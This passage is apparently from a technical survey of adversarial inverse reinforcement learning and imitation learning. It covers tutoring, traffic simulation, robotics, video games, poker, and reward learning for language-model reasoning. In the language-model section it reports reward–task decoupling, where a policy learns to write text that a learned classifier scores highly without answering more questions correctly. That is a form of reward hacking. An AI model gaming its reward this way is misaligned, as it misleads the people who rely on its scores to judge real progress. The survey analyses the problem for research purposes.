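Random guessing among three actions would be right a third of the time, so AIRL had learned almost nothing about the students. Energy-based distribution matching (EDM) learns a policy from recorded data alone. It adds a term to behavioural cloning that also fits the policy to the situations that occur in the data. Islam and colleagues propose EM-EDM, which alternates between sorting the students into groups and fitting a separate EDM policy to each group.

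This is weak evidence against AIRL in general. AIRL's policy has to act in an environment during training, and Islam and colleagues had only logs. They argue that simulating students is extremely hard and that learning by trial and error on real students can be unethical, but they do not explain where AIRL's policy acted. Behavioural cloning also did little better than guessing, although it is supervised learning on the same data and differs from EDM by a single term. The large gap between the two suggests that the baselines' settings were partly responsible. Islam and colleagues attribute the poor results to noisy logs and to the baselines' inability to account for the distribution of states. The second explanation applies to behavioural cloning but not to GAIL, whose discriminator compares states as well as actions.

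Even predicting every choice correctly would not identify what the students wanted. A student who keeps watching worked examples may want to understand the method, finish sooner or avoid making mistakes, and all three motives would lead to the same choice. Islam and colleagues interpret the four groups that EM-EDM found in the first test as evidence of different reward functions, but the groups did not differ significantly in final score, learning gain or training time.

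They also infer that the students cared more about learning than about saving time. Their evidence is that a reinforcement learning policy rewarded for learning gains matched 37.6% of the students' choices, compared with 29.6% for one also rewarded for speed. Both figures are close to what guessing would achieve, and the two policies were trained on different sets of logs.

A more useful test is whether a learned policy helps people. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) reports a classroom trial of a policy learned with EDM. The policy intervened only when a student's choice differed from its own. Students with this policy scored significantly higher on the final test than those who received no adaptive guidance. The trial shows that researchers can measure the benefit of imitation without knowing anyone's reward, though it did not involve AIRL or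 test a recovered reward.

### Driving like recorded drivers

Simulated traffic is a harder test of a learned driver than matching single actions, because the driver's mistakes have consequences. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to control all the traffic in scenes that drones had filmed at junctions, merging lanes and roundabouts. They simulated each scene for ten seconds and compared the result with the recording. The results below are for INTERACTION, a public dataset with 38,255 recorded trajectories.

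| Method | Error in final position | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 17.44 m | 22.59% | 30.65% |
| Behavioural cloning | 10.28 m | 13.98% | 9.65% |
| Earlier AIRL model, fixed bonus | 8.51 m | 1.38% | 0.36% |
| Earlier AIRL model, adaptive bonus | 9.05 m | 0.70% | 0.30% |
| New AIRL model, adaptive bonus | 8.34 m | 0.38% | 0.30% |

The behavioural cloning model used the same kind of network as the new AIRL model, so the difference in their results comes mainly from the training method. AIRL also did better in unfamiliar places. When Konstantinidis and colleagues trained both models on a second dataset, recorded mostly in Germany, and tested them on INTERACTION, which also covers China and the United States, AIRL's vehicles collided 0.51% of the time and behavioural cloning's 19.69%. This is good evidence that adversarial training on human data can produce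 robust behaviour.

The bonus in the table corrects for termination bias, which here can lead cars to crash early. The earlier model added a fixed 5 to the reward at every step. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the bonus in every round to keep the average reward at a chosen target, which is 33 per step for INTERACTION. Applied to the earlier model, this adjustment halved collisions but increased position error. Raising the target generally made driving safer, but beyond a certain point the cars strayed further from the recorded paths.

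Some of the low collision rate therefore comes from a bonus the researchers set, not from anything AIRL inferred about drivers. Konstantinidis and colleagues also describe the discriminator as an ordinary classifier combined with AIRL's reward formula, so training produces no separate reward term g to transfer.

Other work on traffic makes stronger claims about the reward. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) equates the output of g with the true reward, but evaluates training by how closely the generated trajectories match real ones, a test that many rewards could pass.

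*Ratatouille* (2025) studies robots that move among pedestrians, using a different imitation method. It repeats its physical experiment in simulation with a programmed expert whose reward is known, and measures how much of that reward the learner earns. This check can reveal a faulty method, but it assumes that the expert maximises a reward. The program does so by design, but a person in a crowd may not.

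### When the reward and the person disagree

Kim, Jeong and colleagues examined the learned reward itself in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026). They used recordings of 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. On episodes held back from training, AIRL's most probable action matched the person's action 54.9% of the time for the crossing and 62.9% for the highway, compared with 68.9% and 79.4% for behavioural cloning.

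When the policies played the games themselves, the ranking was less clear. Behavioural cloning came closer than AIRL to the participants' success rate in the crossing task, but AIRL came slightly closer on the highway.

Kim and colleagues then compared AIRL's reward for stepping forward with its reward for standing still in ten kinds of situation, which differed in the person's position and how close the cars were. The reward was higher for stepping forward in all ten, but participants stood still more often than they stepped forward in six. The reward could still be correct, because it scores only the current step, and people who want to reach the other side also plan ahead and will wait for a car to pass.

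Human rewards are hard to infer because the same behaviour can result from a person's preferences or from limited planning. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may care little about collisions, or may care a great deal but not have planned far enough ahead. Standard AIRL assumes that people plan over the whole future, so it attributes short-sighted behaviour to their preferences. A more realistic model of planning could produce a different reward from the same recordings.

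Kim and colleagues' version of AIRL trains several policies with different time horizons but a shared reward, and another network mixes them according to the situation. It raised accuracy to 64.7% and 71.8%, still below behavioural cloning. Its rewards correlated with those of standard AIRL at about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Rewards from separate runs of standard AIRL correlated with each other at about 0.84. AIRL therefore recovers fairly similar rewards across runs on these data, but those rewards could all contain the same error.

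### Imperfect demonstrators

The maximum entropy model allows for occasional slips, but it cannot detect when a whole set of demonstrations is mediocre. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) tested this case in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, using a physical robot arm that learned a topspin table tennis stroke. They guided the arm through five weak strokes that barely got the ball over the net and gave it little speed or spin.

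AIRL's strokes succeeded only 20% of the time, and its returns were not significantly faster than the demonstrations and had no more spin. This is a failure if the goal is a good stroke, although under its assumptions, AIRL should copy the demonstrated strokes even when they are weak.

Chen and colleagues' method starts from AIRL's policy and reward. It adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy, uses AIRL's reward to estimate how quickly performance declines, and fits a smooth curve to those estimates. It then trains a new reward to follow that curve. Because the new reward reflects what makes a stroke worse, it can favor strokes better than those demonstrated. On the robot, the resulting policy succeeded 75% of the time, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's. However, the method relies on noise making performance steadily worse.

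Their simulations also show a weakness in AIRL's reward. Chen and colleagues argue that the reward is biased towards judging AIRL's current policy, so they added noise to that policy during training to include worse behaviour. On the simulated ant, this raised the correlation between their final reward and the true one from 0.615 to 0.970. The improvement was much smaller on Half-Cheetah, from 0.917 to 0.941.

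Differences between demonstrators cause a further problem. If one driver brakes early and another late, a method that assumes a single reward has to fit that reward to both, and it may describe neither driver well. More data does not necessarily help. Islam found that adding weaker demonstrations without ranking them by quality made the learned policies worse, but that the mixed data was useful once ranked.

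In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to infer the ranking. They treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture of steps from one good policy and one bad policy, in unknown proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each step, and its predictions help to separate the two policies. On simulated control tasks, this worked even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were good. But the demonstrations alone don't show which policy is the good one, so an expert has to label at least one step.

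## Video games and other hard tasks

The state of a simulated humanoid is a list of 376 numbers, while the state of an Atari game, as researchers usually give it to a learner, has 28,224 (four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels). Guided cost learning had already failed to learn a cost from images on the PR2 robot. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) found that AIRL did no better than random play on Atari until they changed how they trained it.

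### What makes a game hard

Image size alone does not explain this failure. By 2018, reinforcement learning with the true reward outperformed people on 70% of Atari games, using the same images. But it needed millions of frames, which it collected by playing, whereas an IRL method has to work with the few games an expert is willing to record. Tucker and colleagues also mention a 2017 method that learned rewards for Atari games from people's judgements of which of two clips was better. In most cases, its agents matched agents trained on the true reward, so a network can learn a usable reward from images given suitable information.

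Game rewards also tend to change abruptly. In a shooting game, moving a shot by one pixel can be the difference between earning points and earning nothing, whereas the reward for running usually changes gradually with speed.

Often there are several equally good ways to act. A driver can avoid an obstacle by swerving left or right, and the choice may depend on a tiny difference in position. A reward network that changes too smoothly will score both swerves about equally in nearly identical states. The policy may then alternate between left and right and hit the obstacle. Avoiding this requires a sharp boundary between the states that favour each direction, which is harder to learn than a gradual transition.

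Finally, as in GAIL, the reward changes while the policy trains on it. This causes trouble for algorithms such as PPO, which evaluate an action by comparing the reward that followed with a value network's prediction. If the average reward per step falls from 2 to −1 after a discriminator update, the value network still predicts the old rewards, so every action looks like a mistake until its predictions catch up.

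### When the discriminator memorises

With few demonstrations, a large network can learn to recognise the demonstrated frames, for example by the exact arrangement of cars on the road. Suppose it outputs D = 0.01 for everything else. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), is then −4.6 at every step the policy takes, whether the car is driving well or has just crashed, so the policy can't learn from it which actions are better.

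A discriminator that had learned about driving might output 0.4 for staying on the road and 0.05 for crashing. The rewards would be −0.4 and −2.9, and the policy could improve. But the memorising discriminator classifies the training data better, so training will favour it if the network is large enough.

Tucker and colleagues tested whether the discriminator had overfitted to the demonstrations it saw by showing it new trajectories from the same expert. If it classifies more than half of the new steps as the learner's, it has overfitted. The special form of AIRL's discriminator does not prevent this, because its network f can memorise frames as easily as an ordinary classifier can.

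### AIRL on Catcher and Enduro

For their baseline, Tucker and colleagues changed AIRL only as much as it needed to run on games. They used convolutional networks, designed for images, replaced continuous torques with a fixed list of actions, and trained the policy with PPO. The demonstrations were eight trajectories from a program trained on the true reward. The baseline scored some points in Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, but never beat random play on Atari.

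They then made three changes:

- *More background samples.* The baseline trained its discriminator on the policy's latest 1,024 steps and an equal number of expert steps. The new version used steps from several rounds of policy training. Guided cost learning already reused old samples, and Fu and colleagues described doing so for AIRL, but according to Tucker and colleagues the original AIRL code used only the latest batch.
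- *Reward normalisation.* After each discriminator update, the program shifted and rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread. This keeps the value network's predictions from becoming badly wrong, although shifting the reward can affect behaviour if episodes vary in length.
- *An autoencoder.* This is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The reward network received the short list, while the policy still saw the full image.

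Ordinary autoencoders tended to lose the ball in games such as Pong. A four-pixel ball makes up only 0.06% of an 84-by-84 frame, so leaving it out barely affects the average error. Tucker and colleagues designed an autoencoder that assigns each pixel to one of a few types of object, each with its own typical shade. This design suits games with few colours, and it reproduced the ball much more sharply.

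On Catcher, the best versions came close to the expert. The extra background samples helped most, and the autoencoder did not help, perhaps because the images were simple. Letting the reward depend on the action also made little difference. Results varied widely for every version.

Enduro, an Atari racing game, was much harder. The baseline scored zero, the same as random play. With more background samples, AIRL scored some points both with and without the autoencoder, but the expert scored over 400. The policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

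Memorisation was only part of the problem. On Enduro, using the autoencoder with 1,024 frames reduced overfitting more than raising the number of raw frames to over 16,000, but the number of frames affected the score more. Tucker and colleagues suggest that more data has benefits that their overfitting test does not measure. They did not report how much reward normalisation contributed by itself.

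Nobody trained a new policy on the finished reward, so even the good result on Catcher shows only that AIRL can imitate an expert from images.

### A new level in every episode

Many games build a new level at random each time they start, which gives the discriminator another shortcut. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) explains this with a small example. Levels contain 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, so there are 60 combinations. The expert plays three levels, with 3 objects and 4 enemies, 5 and 1, and 7 and 2. If the learner then plays a level with 1 object and 4 enemies, the discriminator can identify the learner from these counts alone.

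To solve this, they had the expert and the learner play the same small set of fixed levels, so the discriminator had to distinguish them by their behaviour rather than by the levels. After training, they held the learned reward fixed and used it to train a new agent on the full game with its random levels.

Sestini and colleagues used AIRL with a state-only reward and changed its training. Like Tucker and colleagues, they normalised the reward and collected more experience from the policy for each discriminator update. They gave all episodes the same length to prevent termination bias. They also kept a reward from an earlier round instead of the final one, which might have overfitted.

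They tested the method on MiniGrid, where an agent must cross two or three rooms to reach a goal, and on three tasks in a dungeon game called DeepCrawl. The experts were again programs trained on the true reward. In MiniGrid, with one demonstration on each of 40 levels, the new agent came close to the expert on random levels. With only 30 levels, the learned reward worked on those levels but not on new ones. Ordinary AIRL, trained directly on random levels, failed with 100 demonstrations and needed 1,000.

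In DeepCrawl, 20 demonstrations were enough for two tasks and 10 for the third, which involved attacking an enemy from a distance. Ordinary AIRL failed on that task even with 1,000. The scores below are average true rewards on random levels.

| Method | Fixed levels (MiniGrid / DeepCrawl) | MiniGrid | Potions | Maze | Ranged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL with fixed levels | 40 / 20 | 12.19 | 3.78 | 141.87 | 2.30 |
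| GAIL | 40 / 20 | 9.00 | 1.71 | 33.77 | 1.01 |
| GAIL | 100 / 100 | 9.21 | 2.38 | 66.00 | 1.11 |

As in Fu and colleagues' transfer tests, the comparison with GAIL is uneven, because only the AIRL agent could train in the new setting. The comparison with ordinary AIRL is more informative and shows that AIRL's reward can train new agents in unfamiliar levels if the discriminator has no easy shortcut.

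However, the reward network in these games received a grid of symbols that identified each wall, door or object, so the study did not test learning from pixels. The number of fixed levels also has to be chosen correctly, and Sestini and colleagues could not know the right number in advance.

They attribute the success to AIRL's separation of reward and shaping, because performance fell when they removed the shaping network h. But performance also fell on the fixed levels, where the reward did not have to transfer. A simpler explanation is that a state-only g without h gives every action in a state the same score, so the discriminator can reach ½ everywhere only if the expert chooses its actions at random. The test shows that state-only AIRL needs h to represent the expert's choices, but not that h made the reward transfer.

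### Poker and a car in a valley

Silue and colleagues applied the state-action version of AIRL to a two-player form of poker, which is difficult because players cannot see each other's cards and learn the result only at the end of a hand. The demonstrations came from a public record of online games with more than a million decisions by strong players.

A new agent trained on AIRL's final reward played against an agent trained on the money won or lost. Both learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The AIRL agent lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folded every hand immediately would lose about 750 thousandths.

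The records omit the cards of players who fold, so they contain no usable examples of folding. This serious gap cannot explain the whole result, because Silue and colleagues' own method, Hybrid-AIRL, used the same records and won 0.096 big blinds per hand. Hybrid-AIRL adds behavioural cloning to the policy's training. It also adds noise to the policy's actions before they reach the discriminator, so that the discriminator continues to receive a range of good and bad play. In poker, it did not use the penalty that requires knowing the true reward. However, its opponent was not a strong player, since these agents had trained against one that played at random.

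A similar failure occurred in MountainCar, a much simpler task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The state is just two numbers, position and speed, so Silue and colleagues could map the action that AIRL's reward favoured in each state. The reward was strongly biased towards pushing right and did not favour coasting in any state. A new agent trained on it never learned to rock the car.

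Yet they report that AIRL's own policies eventually became effective on their standard benchmarks, including MountainCar. A fully trained state-action reward would favour the expert's usual action in every state, so the map shows that a reward can be far from correct even when the policy trained with it performs well.

### Atari scores since 2018

More recent methods have far exceeded the 2018 Atari scores without access to the true reward. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, recorded a trained program playing each of six Atari games until it lost its first life, and gave the learner 10% of that recording. Their method averaged 5.33 times the trained program's score and beat it in all six games.

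The method, called ILDE, adds three rewards together. The *imitation reward* comes from VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits how much information about each state the discriminator can use, which makes the demonstration harder to memorise. The *curiosity reward* is high where a model trained on the demonstration wrongly predicts what happens next. The *exploration bonus* is high for states unlike those the agent has recently visited.

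| Rewards used | Average score relative to expert | Games above expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (VAIL) | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity and exploration | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Most of the improvement came from the curiosity reward. Adding the imitation reward to the other two raised the average from 4.71 to 5.33, but adding it to the curiosity reward alone lowered the average from 4.87 to 3.50. Scores also varied widely between runs. In Q*bert, ILDE averaged 70,566 with a standard deviation of 75,310, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

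Curiosity works well in these games because a player who survives and makes progress keeps seeing new things. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their success depends partly on this match between novelty and points. A curious agent would therefore score well even if the expert had been trying to do something else. These results show that an agent can score well on Atari games without the true reward, but they don't show that anyone has inferred the expert's reward from images.

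They also help explain the 2018 failure. VAIL has none of the parts that distinguish AIRL from GAIL, and it also scored far below the expert in most games. Learning from images with very little data is hard for adversarial imitation in general.

### The reward formula in small games

AIRL's formula for the policy's reward has its own weakness. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared reward formulas using the same ordinary discriminator and settings. They used ten demonstrations per task, kept every twentieth step, and averaged the results over 16 runs.

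AIRL's formula did slightly better than GAIL's on five robots in the Brax physics simulator, but it did poorly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Chirra and colleagues think the reason is termination bias. The robot episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, but the games could end early, and fixing their length had made performance much worse.

With a well-trained discriminator D, AIRL's reward is the log of how often the expert takes a step divided by how often the learner does. In Space Invaders, this log ratio was usually between −1 and 0 during training, so AIRL's rewards were mostly negative. GAIL's reward, here −log(1 − D), is always positive.

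| Log ratio | AIRL's formula | GAIL's formula | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.64 |

The last column is a formula that Chirra and colleagues found by having a language model propose and combine 200 candidates. They scored each one by how closely the resulting policy matched the expert in Space Invaders. The winner, which they call DAIL, is

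reward = ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the log ratio. It beat the existing formulas on the other MinAtar games and on most measures on the robots, although AIRL's formula had a slightly higher median there.

DAIL's reward is always positive, which also encourages survival, but GAIL's has the same advantage. Chirra and colleagues attribute DAIL's lead over GAIL to the top row of the table, where the log ratio is −2. That ratio is typical of random play, and GAIL still gives it a reward of 0.13 per step, while DAIL gives it almost none.

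They also tested several common ways of stopping a discriminator from overfitting. Without any of them, GAIL averaged 0.85 on three MinAtar games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. It averaged 0.76 with a penalty on large parameters, 0.73 with a penalty on sharp changes in the discriminator's output, and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. The settings for these methods came from Orsini and colleagues' study of other tasks, so better tuning might help. But methods that reduce overfitting can also keep the discriminator from learning the sharp distinctions that games require.

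As in most of Orsini and colleagues' study, the discriminator was an ordinary one, so these experiments left no learned reward to test.

### Recovering a reward without the loop

Many of these difficulties arise because the reward and the policy are trained against each other. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by learning the reward in a fixed sequence of steps, each done once.

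They first train a *diffusion policy* on the demonstrations. This network learns which small change to an action would make it more probable for the expert, and uses such changes to gradually refine random noise into an action. Under the maximum entropy model, log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), up to a scale factor. Since V does not depend on the action, the change that makes the action more probable also raises Q. The diffusion policy therefore shows how Q varies between similar actions in a state.

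It does not show how high Q is overall, so Q could still be off by any amount b(s) that depends only on the state. Chen and colleagues choose b to keep the resulting rewards small and to make Q zero once an episode has ended. The reward then follows from

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s').

Adding b to both Q and V adds b(s) − γb(s') to the reward, which is a shaping term with potential −b, so choosing b resolves the shaping ambiguity. Like Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards, this choice is an assumption and is not inferred from the demonstrations.

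The method does not need to run a new policy in the environment during training, although it uses trajectories collected beforehand from a reference policy. AIRL cannot work this way because its discriminator needs samples from the current policy, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out. The loop-free method was also faster. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, it took 1.87 hours on a simulated kitchen task, compared with 9.55 for AIRL, and 0.62 hours on a block-pushing task, compared with 1.57 for AIRL.

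Chen and colleagues compared the learned rewards directly with the true ones on the same states and actions. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, and rank correlation measures how well their orderings agree.

| Task | Demonstrations | AIRL, Pearson / rank | Loop-free, Pearson / rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 2,000 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.91 |
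| Medium maze | 2,000 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.82 |
| Large maze | 2,000 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.87 |
| Franka Kitchen | 19 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.81 |
| Push-T (block pushing) | 200 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.81 |
| Adroit (robot hand turning a pen) | 200 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.85 |

AIRL came fourth of nine methods on average Pearson correlation and third on rank correlation. Its weakest result was on the kitchen task, where a robot arm must complete four subtasks and there were only 19 demonstrations. DRAIL and DIFO, two GAIL-style methods that use diffusion models as discriminators, had average Pearson correlations of 0.63 and 0.68, so AIRL's special discriminator gave it no clear advantage here.

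Unlike EPIC, these correlations do not remove the effect of shaping. In the earlier plate example, the shaped reward has a Pearson correlation of only 0.83 with the true reward, although the two are equivalent. Some of AIRL's shortfall could therefore come from harmless shaping, especially if Chen and colleagues scored f instead of g. Their table has a single entry for AIRL and does not distinguish f from g.

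A high correlation does not guarantee a useful reward. The loop-free method's rewards had almost the same Pearson correlation in the small and large mazes, 0.83 and 0.84. New policies trained on them with soft actor-critic reached the goal 98% of the time in the small maze but only 31% of the time in the large one. The large maze may be harder for soft actor-critic, or errors in the reward may matter more when the path to the goal is longer.

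## Learning rewards for language models from expert text

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a decision problem in which everything but the reward is known. The state is the text so far, including the user's question, and the action is the next token. The language model is the policy, and the demonstrations are answers from experts, who may be people or stronger models. The dynamics just append the token, so if the text so far is "The plate is in the" and the model chooses "rack", the next state is certain to be "The plate is in the rack". An episode ends when the model outputs an end marker.

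### What known dynamics change

In robotics the dynamics are usually unknown, and much of GCL deals with that problem. In text generation they are known and deterministic, since each new token is appended to the text so far. There is therefore no need to fit a dynamics model to a few trials, and the original maximum entropy formula, which is sound only for deterministic dynamics, holds without correction. The partition function still can't be computed exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. But it can be estimated from samples, which take little compute to generate, and the language model gives the exact probability of each one.

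AIRL loses more of its original purpose because its state-only reward is meant to remain valid when the dynamics change, and appending a token always has the same effect. Text also violates the decomposability condition in AIRL's recovery theorem, which requires all states to be linked. "The plate is clean" and "The plate is broken" are linked because "The plate is" can lead to either in one step, but neither is linked to "The cup is broken" or to any text of a different length. Even a perfect discriminator would therefore leave some shaping in the learned reward, although this would be harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same.

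The question, the subject and the model that writes the answer can change. A reward for text is reusable if it still scores answers correctly when they do.

Language models usually learn from expert text through supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the bound on cloning's loss grows with the square of the task's length, so the bound is a hundred times larger for a text ten times as long. Inverse reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the model trains on texts it generates.

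### Choosing examples by their answers

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which adapts AIRL to demonstrations that consist of step-by-step reasoning and a final answer.

A direct translation of AIRL would train a classifier to separate the expert's texts from the model's. But experts and models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with reasoning, such as length and layout, and a classifier can use these without checking a single calculation. Video games had the same problem when the discriminator memorised frames. R-AIRL therefore assigns most labels according to the answer:

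| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| Expert's reasoning | Positive |
| Model's reasoning, same answer as the expert | Positive |
| Model's reasoning, different answer | Negative |
| Expert's reasoning with errors inserted | Negative |

Both classes now include text in the model's style and text in the expert's. For school maths problems, a program inserted the errors by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers slightly or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT-5.2 wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options.

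The classifier is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number per token. The classifier converts this number into D, the probability that the text up to that token belongs to the positive class. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL.

Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions. The *sparse* version scores only the last token, the *interval* version scores every fifteenth token, and the *dense* version scores every token. A token without its own score takes the score of the next token that has one.

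To update the policy, the program samples eight answers to each question and averages the token rewards within each answer. Averaging prevents longer answers from scoring higher just because of their length, a form of termination bias. The program then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, as in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For example, four answers with average rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would receive scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token in an answer receives the same score, so even in the dense version the update does not distinguish good steps from bad ones.

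Training starts with 250 updates of the classifier alone. Each of the next 400 rounds consists of three classifier updates and one policy update. The classifier trains on new examples and examples from the 50 most recent batches.

### Results on reasoning questions

The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions: school maths (GSM8K), mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exams (MedReason). These are the percentages of GSM8K questions that each model answered correctly on one attempt:

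| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Reward for correct answers | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

The best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. The sparse version alone won the same seven, so the result does not depend on picking the best version after seeing the results. Only the three wins on GSM8K were large, at 14 to 16 points. The other four were below 3 points, and their confidence intervals overlap with those for fine-tuning.

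Fine-tuning may also be a weak baseline. The models had already been through instruction training, and the comparison omits how well they did before any further training. In a separate experiment on harder maths, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) found in *Escaping the Verifier* that fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 44.2% to 42.3%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that checks each answer (the last row of the table) beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations. Fanconi and colleagues present R-AIRL as a method for tasks without such a checker. On these benchmarks, though, the expert's answer is normally correct, so comparing the model's answer with it is much the same check. Using that comparison directly as the reward would probably give better results than R-AIRL. R-AIRL adds a classifier that can score new reasoning when no answer is available for comparison.

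In an experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, this check raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31% to 56% and the learned reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the corrupted texts raised that correlation to 0.54 and reduced the reward's correlation with correct formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but barely changed accuracy.

### When the reward rises and accuracy does not

In some runs, the average learned reward rose during training but accuracy on new questions did not. Fanconi and colleagues call this reward–task decoupling and illustrate it with Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro. The policy had learned to write text that the classifier scored highly without giving more correct answers.

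The classifier's accuracy can hide this problem. Accuracy near 50% signals success in a GAN, but a classifier that the policy has fooled also scores 50%. In R-AIRL the two classes differ in their answers, so a classifier that could still tell right answers from wrong ones should stay above 50% while the model makes mistakes. The researchers could detect the failure only because they had correct answers to test against, and they used such answers to choose which saved version of each model to report. A user without correct answers would need another way to decide when to stop training.

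Decoupling was more common with denser rewards. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. The labels probably contribute too. If the first mistake in a 200-token solution comes at token 150, the dense version still trains the classifier to label the 149 correct tokens before it as negative. But Qwen3-4B reached 89.6% on GSM8K with dense rewards, almost as high as with the sparse reward.

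### Reranking and finding mistakes

A finished classifier can also choose among several answers without further training. For each question, the program samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice from the same 16 in 26 of 27 settings.

The weakest model in the GSM8K table, the dense version of Qwen2.5-7B, had the largest gain, 17.4 points. Its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.7%, still far below the 85.8% that the sparse version achieved with a single attempt. Most of the other gains were below 6 points.

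Majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no learned reward, is a harder baseline to beat. With 16 samples from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, voting gained 15.6 points, the sparse reward gained 11.3, and weighting the votes by the reward gained 16.4. With two samples, voting gained 0.3 points and the reward gained 6.0, so the learned reward is most useful when there are few samples to choose from.

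There is also some evidence of transfer. Fanconi and colleagues used classifiers based on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to rank answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, including answers on subjects outside the classifier's training data. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

The paper tests whether the reward can locate a mistake by changing one operator or number in correct GSM8K solutions and finding where the reward drops most sharply. With the interval version on Llama3.1-8B, this point was within seven tokens of the change 86.1% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. The dense version's result is more convincing, because it came within one token 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But the classifier had trained on the same kinds of artificial error. For mistakes that models make naturally, the paper gives individual examples but no success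 rate.

### The parts of AIRL that are missing

R-AIRL takes its alternating updates and reward formula from AIRL. Its classifier omits the shaping term and the policy's action probabilities, though a language model could easily supply those probabilities. Its reward is the classifier's raw output, as in most of Orsini and colleagues' experiments.

The theorems about recovering the expert's reward therefore do not apply. They also assume that the discriminator compares the expert's behaviour with the policy's, whereas R-AIRL puts some of the policy's texts in the same class as the expert's. This has a practical advantage, because AIRL's training signal disappears when the policy matches the expert, while a classifier that separates right answers from wrong ones can remain informative. R-AIRL's reward is best understood as an estimate of whether reasoning will lead to the expert's answer,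 and it does not show what the expert was trying to achieve.

### A critic that compares two answers

Many experts publish answers without the reasoning behind them. To fit a reasoning model to such answers exactly, a program would have to sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to each one, which is as impractical as computing Z. Cai and colleagues avoid the sum by learning a reward for final answers. They assume that the best policy gives an answer a with probability proportional to

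π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where π_ref is the original model and β controls how far the policy may move from it. This is the maximum entropy model with a baseline, as in relative entropy IRL. The gradient also has the same two halves as in GCL.

In their method, RARO, a *critic* receives a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons in words, then either picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, the critic earns 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie is the better option unless the critic is more than 55% sure of its choice. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie. A policy that gives exactly the expert's answer can therefore earn a steady reward. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess, and the policy's reward would vary at random.

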